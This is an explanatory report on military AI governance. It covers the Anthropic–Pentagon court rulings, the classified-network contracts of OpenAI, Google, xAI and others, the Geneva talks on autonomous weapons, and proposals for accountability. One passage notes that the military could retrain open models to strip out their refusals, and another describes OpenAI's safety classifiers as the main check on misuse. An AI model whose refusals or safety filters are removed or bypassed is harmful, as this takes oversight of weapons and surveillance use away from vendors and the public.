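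Her objection is strong. Manipulating a product usually means tampering with it, and a company that tells its customer what the product will not do is not tampering. The majority's best answer is that the parties disagreed about what the contract permitted. If Anthropic built its own reading into the next model, the Pentagon might discover the disagreement only when the model refused a task. That danger is narrower than the one Hegseth described in February, and a clearer contract and better tests could reduce it, although the majority left that judgement to him.

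The rulings are harder to reconcile on the constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, although Hegseth had made both designations on the same day in the same dispute. But the courts were reviewing different acts, and Lin also considered the social media posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contained far wider bans. A court could reasonably find that those posts were punishment and that a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work was not. The D.C. Circuit also rejected the due process claim, five weeks after it ruled for Hesai.

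### What the judges left open

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and reject one whose terms it dislikes. They disagreed about what else it may do to a company that won't agree to its terms. Neither court decided who should control the use of force, or whether a vendor should be able to limit it. They also didn't rule on whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, whether surveillance law has kept up with AI, or whether requiring "any lawful use" in every AI contract is wise.

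The judges also did not have to settle what the two limits meant in practice. In the facts that Lin set out, the Pentagon never told the court that it wanted Claude for a particular autonomous weapon or surveillance programme. It objected in principle to a supplier setting limits. Anthropic was defending limits that it could not enforce, and it would probably never have discovered a breach. The practical stakes in early 2026 may therefore have been smaller than either side's language suggested, though they would grow as models became more capable.

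Together, the two rulings leave other vendors unsure what they risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Under Lin's ruling, a company can reject the terms, explain why in public and lose only the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a company risks a designation if it builds restrictions into its product and the Pentagon reasonably fears it will add more. That gives vendors a reason to put their limits in the contract rather than the model, even though the military can break contractual limits without the company knowing. It may also discourage companies from telling the Pentagon about their models' refusals, which commanders need to know about before they rely on a model in combat.

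### After the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Appeals courts seldom agree to this, but the judges will have Henderson's dissent to consider. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government had also appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, and the appeals court in San Francisco had put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

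For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies.

It is less clear how much the military still uses Claude. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Lin's March order then suspended part of the basis for that instruction. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said the administration was reportedly complying with her order and letting government staff and contractors keep using Claude. The Clearinghouse's summary says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had not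 yet lost its federal contracts. In September, the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had begun removing Claude earlier in the year, but did not say that it had finished.

Meanwhile, parts of the government were adopting a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. In April the company briefed officials on the model, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei talked with senior White House staff about working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so it was apparently installing an Anthropic model while other parts of the department had orders to remove one.

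## What Google, OpenAI and other companies agreed to

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, eight other companies agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks with AI models or computing services for any lawful operational use. One of them was Google, which had given up a military AI project in 2018 because its staff objected.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained software on frames that people had labelled, to pick out objects such as vehicles and mark them for an analyst. Google supplied some of the technology. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* reports that Google describes its work as "non-offensive", but points out that the software could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Both descriptions are fair,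 because marking a truck on a screen does not itself harm anyone, but an officer may start from that mark when choosing what to attack.

By 4 April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) put the total at about 4,000 and reported a dozen resignations. The employees wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". They answered the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part by writing that this made the work no less risky for Google, which reaches into the lives of billions of people (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

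In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, other technology mainly meant to injure people, or surveillance tools that break international norms. It did not give up military work altogether, as *An open letter to tell Google* (Casilli, 2018) noted at the time.

Other companies kept working on Maven. ECS Federal, a technology and staffing company, held a $142 million contract for the project, and Palantir now builds the Maven Smart System. It is hard to trace who did Google's share of the work. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon had deleted public records of about $200 million in contracts, including ECS Federal's, and that an official cited national security exemptions.

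There is no public evidence that Google's withdrawal changed what the military did. It may have slowed Maven for a while, but by 2026 American forces were using the system to prepare strikes in Iran. The employees had asked Google to stay out of the business of war, and for several years it largely did. But the protest failed to limit drone strikes because the Pentagon could buy similar software from someone else.

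### From the pledge to a classified contract

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help protect them. That July, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contracts, which The Intercept sued to obtain. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

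Google still turned down some work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that respond to spoken commands, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

On 27 April more than 560 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Hours later The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed a deal to do such work. The 2018 employee letter against military work had gathered about seven times as many signatures, when the company was roughly half the size. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, wrote that employees' leverage now appears limited. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, so if Google had refused, it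 would have lost the business and the Pentagon would still have had a model to use.

Google has not published its contract with the Pentagon, and Reuters said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify The Information's account of the terms. According to that account, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the system is not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and that the military "should not" use it for either without "appropriate" human oversight and control. Google reportedly has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

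If the report is accurate, these terms hardly restrict the Pentagon. Lawyers usually read "shall not" as a duty, but "should not" may be only advice. The Pentagon would also presumably decide what oversight is appropriate. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained of "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight. The best defence of Google's position is that it leaves decisions about force with officials who answer to voters. The Pentagon said Anthropic had proposed that commanders ask the company for exceptions, but a commander using Google's Gemini model would never have to ask Google for one.

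### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses in its terms of service until 2024. On 27 February 2026, within hours of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as assigning citizens social credit scores. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and had opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

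The parts of the contract that OpenAI published restrict the Pentagon less than the company's red lines do. They let the Pentagon use the software for "all lawful purposes". They bar the software from being used to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the main policy, Directive 3000.09, lets officials approve weapons that find their own targets after launch. Read alone, the published clause would arguably let OpenAI's software direct a weapon that officials had approved.

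OpenAI's contract at first ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and tied this limit to a list of existing laws. Tech Policy Press objected that OpenAI was treating legal compliance as a sufficient safeguard, although the government regards some domestic mass surveillance as legal. On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The new wording is close to what Anthropic had wanted.

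The new wording covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an agency that picks up Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners could say it had not intended to. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether the AI contracts allow such incidental surveillance (Warren, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they could do so only after a further change to the contract, which OpenAI would have to accept.

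### Restating the law or adding to it

Under some contract limits, the military promises only to follow existing statutes and policies when it uses a product. Other limits forbid uses that would otherwise be legal.

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants to buy a year of phone location data on everyone in Phoenix and have a model work out where each person lives, worships and sees a doctor. If government lawyers consider this legal, a contract clause that only restates the law permits it, but OpenAI's March amendment appears to forbid it. If Congress later banned buying such data, the analyst would have to stop under either contract. If Congress instead loosened the surveillance laws, the clause that restates the law would permit more, while a limit that goes beyond the law would stay in force until both parties agreed to change it.

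Department policy is easier to change than a statute, and the Pentagon already has orders to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. If a vendor's contract refers simply to "Department policy", a policy change could remove the limit without any amendment to the contract.

A company can guard against this by tying the contract to the rules in force on a certain date. OpenAI says its contract does this, requiring the military to follow the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today" even if they later change. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without giving a date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later changes to the rules would apply.

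A limit that restates the law may still give the company grounds to end the contract if the military breaks the law, and it lets an engineer raise a breach as a contractual problem. But its value depends on whether the Pentagon follows its own rules. OpenAI's contract refers to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". KJZZ reported that when the Government Accountability Office asked about 10 AI projects, most of the teams had taken "at least initial steps" towards the department's tenets of responsible AI, which suggests that the protocols were not yet well established.

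### The control OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI relies on technical protections as well as the contract. It runs what it calls a safety stack, which is software around the model that includes classifiers to sort requests as permitted or forbidden. It says it has "full discretion" over this software and can update it. It supplies the model only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It also has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop".

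The cloud-only rule is a practical obstacle to autonomous weapons. A drone that must keep finding targets after an enemy jams its radio link needs a model on board, which OpenAI does not provide. The rule does less to prevent a model in a data centre from assigning targets to drones that still have a connection. OpenAI's confidence that this cannot happen therefore depends on its classifiers and staff.

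The staff have two jobs that may conflict. According to Biddle, the contract lets OpenAI send engineers to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings" to help the military use the system. An engineer helping a commander use the software may be slow to report that commander for misusing it. If the engineer did report it, secrecy rules would probably keep the complaint within a small group of people with clearances.

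By its own account, OpenAI has more power over a working military system than Anthropic had. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see what officers typed into Claude, alter the model or switch it off. OpenAI says it can check for breaches itself and update its filters while the military is using the service. If Hegseth had mainly worried that a vendor might interfere with software during an operation, OpenAI's deal should have worried him more. He may have trusted OpenAI more, or the contract may restrict how OpenAI uses this control. When the Pentagon released the contract, it blacked out the entire section called "System Oversight".

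*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents released to The Intercept that show the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The request had a reasonable purpose, since a model that refuses lawful work is a nuisance in an office and dangerous in combat. Whether OpenAI agreed is disputed. On 6 February, both sides signed a document that appears to accept a version of the contract with the same number as the one containing the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon also denies that the final contract contains it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, but it published the documents, so readers can check their wording, though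 not that of the final contract.

### xAI and the other signatories

xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, reached its own deal for classified work in February 2026. SpaceX therefore supplies the military with both satellite links and an AI model, Grok. None of the xAI or Google papers that The Intercept has received contains an oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government had not yet released the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

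On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). Oracle was added soon after. The Pentagon disclosed little about the terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". An unnamed person quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) said that the agreement with one company, which the article does not name, calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights.

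Nvidia and Reflection are unusual because they work on open models, which a customer can inspect and modify. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that this makes the models easier to adapt for defence. The military could also retrain a copy to remove its refusals, and the companies would have no technical way to enforce any limits in their licences. Reflection had not released a model when it signed.

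The contracts are also hard for Congress to examine. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hold "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from some federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon can spend up to $500 million on one without notifying Congress, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), so awards of $200 million fall below the threshold. In her July letter, Warren asked for the full text of all eight classified agreements and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms that it refused Anthropic.

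The table compares the terms as far as they are known. Anthropic's come from court records, OpenAI's from the company's own account, and Google's from a press report.

| Vendor | Limits named | Who interprets them | What the vendor can see | What it can do on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Disputed between the two sides; a court could decide | Nothing that officers type | Complain, sue or withhold the next model |
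| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons, or other high-stakes decisions, where the rules require a human | Mainly the government, because the limits refer to its laws and policies; OpenAI sets its own filters | Enough to check its red lines, by its own account; details secret | Update its filters or end the contract, by its own account |
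| Google | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | Probably the government | Not public | No veto; other remedies not public |
| xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Not public beyond "lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Nvidia, Reflection | Not public beyond "lawful operational use" | Not public | Probably nothing, if the military runs its own copy | Probably little beyond a legal claim |

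OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But suppliers under ordinary federal contracts usually have to keep working while a dispute is resolved. Other transaction agreements do not have to include that rule, so whether OpenAI could stop work during a dispute depends on clauses it has not published. The company would also have to discover the breach and be willing to cut off troops who might be relying on the service.

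Even then, the Pentagon would have other models to use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC in May that it would have been irresponsible to rely on one company. By the end of August, military staff could use Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

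## Rules proposed in Geneva and in national legislatures

The terms on which vendors supply the Pentagon are mostly secret, and the two sides can change them by agreement. Public rules could cover every supplier and commander. Diplomats in Geneva have been trying for more than a decade to agree on such rules for autonomous weapons, and legislators and legal scholars have proposed others.

### The expert group and its principles

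The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. Its protocols restrict particular arms, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts to study autonomous weapons. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so any state can block wording it opposes.

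In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, two of which concern who answers for the use of a weapon. Under the first, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the second, states should ensure accountability, including by operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since.

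The principles are not binding, but a government that accepts them cannot blame a bad strike on the software. They are less useful for identifying who should answer for it. In the earlier hypothetical, when the colonel's loitering weapon hit the ambulance, she, the captain and the sergeant all belonged to a responsible human chain of command, and none of them had committed a crime.

In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a single draft and revised it during the talks. The December 2025 version is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The text was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

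That draft said the laws of war impose duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It repeated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and added that states "must ensure individual accountability". States also had to have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that might have broken the law. That requirement went further than the 2019 principles, because a government that never investigated would have broken a specific rule. But states had to ensure individual accountability only "in accordance with their obligations" under existing law, so the draft created no new offence with which to charge the colonel.

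### Human control

Campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful control. Panama similarly argued in the talks that human control matters for determining who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon is involved in a war crime.

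The United States has resisted such terms for years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records its objections to a related phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation said in 2025 that the term was new, that existing law did not require it and that states understood it differently. In March 2026 it reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. This is close to the Pentagon's directive, which calls for appropriate judgment and care but does not require control.

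The December draft used the phrase the Americans disliked, then listed measures for putting it into practice. States should:

1. Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
2. Make sure the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
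3. Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
4. Make sure someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.
5. Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The colonel's weapon could have complied with every measure in the draft. She had already limited its targets, area and time. Nobody could recall it through the jammed link, but the draft would have allowed a self-destruct mechanism instead. These measures reduce the number of civilians a weapon can hit by mistake, but they don't improve its software's ability to recognise an ambulance.

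The draft also prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. That rule might have stopped the colonel if testers had never tried the software on an ambulance, because then nobody could have known how it would react to one.

### The order of the words

In the final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows that the order mattered to delegations because "human" could describe both nouns in the old wording but clearly describes only "judgment" in the new one. Under the new wording, the control could come from the weapon's design or settings.

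Israel supported the change because some might read the old phrase as requiring people to supervise a weapon throughout its operation. It said people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, plan the mission and activate it. Singapore objected to a separate Irish proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". An air defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and Singapore doubted that a person could usefully intervene in that time.

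The Vincennes and Patriot crews had a minute or more and still made fatal mistakes, so Singapore's doubt is reasonable. But that doubt applies far more to a defensive gun or missile battery than to a drone that circles a valley for an hour and a half.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a middle position. It said those laws require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but do not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon itself. On this view, a commander can exercise control before launch by choosing where, when and against what to use the weapon. The ICRC said the listed measures were a minimum and that states could not treat them as optional. Canada replied that the measures were not existing obligations and that states did not have to apply all of them.

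Bangladesh worried that control exercised "directly or indirectly" could become remote or purely procedural. If a commander can meet the requirement for control in advance, an investigator has a decision to examine, but the person who made it may have known very little about the people eventually attacked.

### What the September report lost

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. In *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript from the following week, the chair says the report includes a definition of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, ways to reduce risks, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

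Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes what the group cut. The final text no longer referred to:

- the design and development of the weapons;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Human Rights Watch says that "certain states, including Russia and the United States" insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, but does not say which state demanded which change. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

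The group also narrowed the law the text refers to. Earlier drafts referred to international law, "in particular" the laws of war. Human Rights Watch says the final text covers only the laws of war, while the chair said it covers international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had proposed a change to this paragraph. Canada supported it, and Britain thought the paragraph would still cover all the relevant obligations. The chair's description leaves more room to argue that human rights law applies, and Panama had pointed out that the laws of war are not the only rules that apply in a conflict.

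Traceability is probably the most serious loss for anyone trying to find out who should answer. An investigator in the valley would want a record of what the sensors showed and why the software labelled an ambulance as a launcher. Without one, she might not be able to tell a design fault from a failure to test or an enemy trick. In a working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) had linked the paragraph on traceability to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, because people cannot reliably limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict.

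Removing the language on design and development matters because the mistake in the valley began with the people who built and tested the software. The text still provided for legal reviews of weapons, which cover some of the same ground. But Turkey stated for the record that each country would conduct these reviews according to its own obligations. It also said the wording on control created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. Governments reached consensus partly because they could interpret the same text differently.

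When the report was presented, Russia told the other members that existing law already applied in full, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of control. If states choose their own, the rules will do little to constrain a government that wants very loose control.

### Software and companies outside the text

The group's work does not cover decision-support systems. The December draft defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Lavender and Maven fall outside this definition because people approved the targets, even though they seem to have checked very little.

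On the last evening, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to be covered even while its crew approves each launch, because it can also fire by itself. Personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets, but if they specify a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

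The December draft gave vendors no duties of their own, and nothing in the chair's summary suggests that the final report did. The draft did require states to take steps against violations by "persons" under their jurisdiction, which a government could use as a reason to regulate companies. Its other references to business were mainly protective. It said states could bear in mind "commercial restrictions on proprietary information" when sharing their experience of weapons reviews. Turkey went further and said the report should not require anyone to share source code or training data, which an investigator may need to explain a misclassification.

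A separate UN process might eventually deal with targeting software. Governments held the first informal exchanges on military AI in general in Geneva in June 2026, according to *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) by GCSP, a Geneva think tank. GCSP thought these exchanges could lead to a permanent forum, but expected the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

### The November conference

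The treaty's members met from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with increasingly autonomous drones, was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

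After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, the members gave the expert group two more years. The group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026, and the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

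Nakamitsu has a point, because the group previously had only to formulate elements of an instrument and must now produce the instrument itself. But the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can also block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would have wide support, since 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument. But the United States, Russia and China did not join either of the earlier bans, and a treaty without them would leave much of the world's most advanced weaponry unregulated.

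### A named officer in Australia, a bill in Washington

A country can adopt rules for its own forces without waiting for an agreement in Geneva. Australia's 2025 policy requires a named accountable officer for each AI-enabled function. This goes further than the 2019 principles, which call only for a responsible chain of command. It also avoids the main gap in the Geneva definition, because ranking targets counts as an AI-enabled function even when a person fires the weapon. If a similar rule had applied to Maven, one officer would have had to know whether the software checked for outdated intelligence, and Central Command's staff could have asked that officer before the war.

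Naming an accountable officer is fair only if that officer can refuse to approve the function or can switch it off. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person blamed for a system they had little control over. An accountable officer could easily become one if the vendor withheld its test results and senior commanders set the deadline. A victim's family also wouldn't learn who was accountable if the government kept the name secret.

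The US Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon for reports on autonomous weapons and let it set the standard for human judgment. The 2026 defence authorisation proposals include the measures on the Minab report and on a new command for autonomous systems. The command would change who develops these weapons but would not set a legal test for their use.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though she could reintroduce it once the Democrats take control.

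The first two prohibitions resemble the limits that Anthropic had tried to keep in its contract. As law, they would apply to every vendor's model, and an "any lawful use" clause would no longer permit what they forbid. Officials and courts would interpret them, and no company would have to monitor a secret network. Much would still depend on what counts as "authorisation". If putting a Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as authorising every later launch, the law would change little. If each launch needs separate approval, the battery might be useless against a large missile attack.

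### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that the state should compensate victims of serious violations of the laws of war without anyone having to prove fault, because the responsibility gap can leave criminal courts with nobody to convict. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim money. Many countries already apply a no-fault rule to dangerous activities such as blasting, where a company must pay for a neighbour's broken wall however careful it was.

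In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks. This avoided a problem with a rule that covers only autonomous weapons. Under such a rule, a state would owe compensation if a machine hit an ambulance, but perhaps not if a pilot made the same mistake. A military might then use pilots to save money, even if machines made fewer mistakes.

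The main objection is that a rich state could treat compensation as a running cost. The settlement for Flight 655, for example, was tiny compared with the American defence budget. A state could also pay without anyone having to explain the decision. Crootof meant war torts to complement criminal law, so they do not have to fill every gap in accountability. But governments have little reason to accept open-ended liability. Families would also still have to prove whose weapon it was, and after Minab the United States would not publicly accept that the weapon was its own.

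### Telling the legislature within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose changing the law so that legislatures are told about secret offensive cyber weapons that can act without a person approving each attack and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon, the government would have to disclose the intended targets and foreseeable side effects to a legislative committee with access to secrets. It would also have to confirm that it had identified the responsible unit and commander, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. The committee could later publish a redacted summary.

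A government could easily send a misleading form, so the committee could hold closed sessions to question the staff who carried out the review. Malik and colleagues reason that several officials would find it harder to keep up a false account under questioning than to write one. The arrangement would not require a treaty, and US law already offers a partial model by requiring the president to inform congressional committees of covert action.

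Legislators may not carry out this oversight, however. Political scientists distinguish "police-patrol" oversight, in which a committee looks for problems, from "fire-alarm" oversight, in which it waits for complaints. Patrols take time and win few votes. Malik and colleagues reply that a dated notice would work as an alarm and give the committee a limited task, but they admit they know of no direct test of this. The deadline also runs from the authorisation, so the weapon may already have been used when the committee learns it was authorised.

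The paper's trigger also needs redrafting. The government must confirm "command attribution", among other things, and the paper defines this partly as a commander's failure to take reasonable measures against unlawful use. Taken literally, this definition would require officials to report that failure before anything had gone wrong. A simpler rule would require the name of the authorising commander and a copy of the limits they set. Legislators could extend this rule to physical weapons, and they would have a definite record to compare with what happened.

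### A register of systems and their owners

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register linking each AI system to one or more identified people or organisations. Their plan, published in November, is aimed mainly at businesses, but their definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons, and they discuss an accountable officer in the military chain of command.

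Each registered system would carry machine-readable rules that set out what it may do and on whose authority. Software would check the system's actions against those rules while it was running, keep a record, and allow someone to revoke the authority. In a military version, the mission plan could serve as the rules. The weapon would then check the colonel's limits on area and time before it attacked, and investigators would have a log linking the attack to her order.

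That would restore some of the traceability that the Geneva text lost, but it would not necessarily have saved the people in the ambulance. A rule against attacking ambulances works only if the software can recognize one, and in the valley the software had identified a launcher with high confidence. The jamming could also have stopped anyone from revoking the weapon's authority in time. Blycha and colleagues list defence use as a limit of their design and testing it in practice as an open question. A military register would also be a valuable target for enemy spies, so a government would probably keep it secret. Outsiders would then again depend on a committee or court with the power to open it.

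## Arguments for and against giving companies authority

Until governments adopt rules like these, vendors set some of the few limits on military AI beyond existing law, through their contracts or the design of their products. Critics object that no company should have that power over a democracy's armed forces. Some vendors and academics reply that companies have good reasons to set limits and sometimes a duty to do so. Each side's arguments apply to only some of the five kinds of vendor influence: refusing to sell, agreeing on limits in a contract, training a model to refuse certain requests, cutting off a service in use, and holding a place in the chain of command.

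### Unelected executives

Pentagon officials have stated the democratic objection most bluntly. When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the measures against Anthropic, he wrote in a post, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". After the government later won in court in Washington, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

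Their argument has three premises:

1. In a democracy, only people whom the public can remove, directly or through elected leaders, should decide how to use force.
2. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and no commander can dismiss or court-martial one.
3. A company that limits what the military may do with its product is deciding how to use force.

Few people in this debate dispute the first two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The third is much weaker. If the Pentagon signs a contract that excludes certain uses, officials who answer to the president have agreed to the exclusion. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company's contract in July 2025. Officials who later change their minds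 can look for another supplier. Judge Rita Lin wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US judge sides with Anthropic*).

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, concedes part of this. Its fellow Joel Thayer wrote after Lin's August ruling that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but he objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026), the institute's chief legal officer likewise argues that operational control cannot depend on "a private permission structure". Their argument is therefore mainly about what a company may do once the military depends on it.

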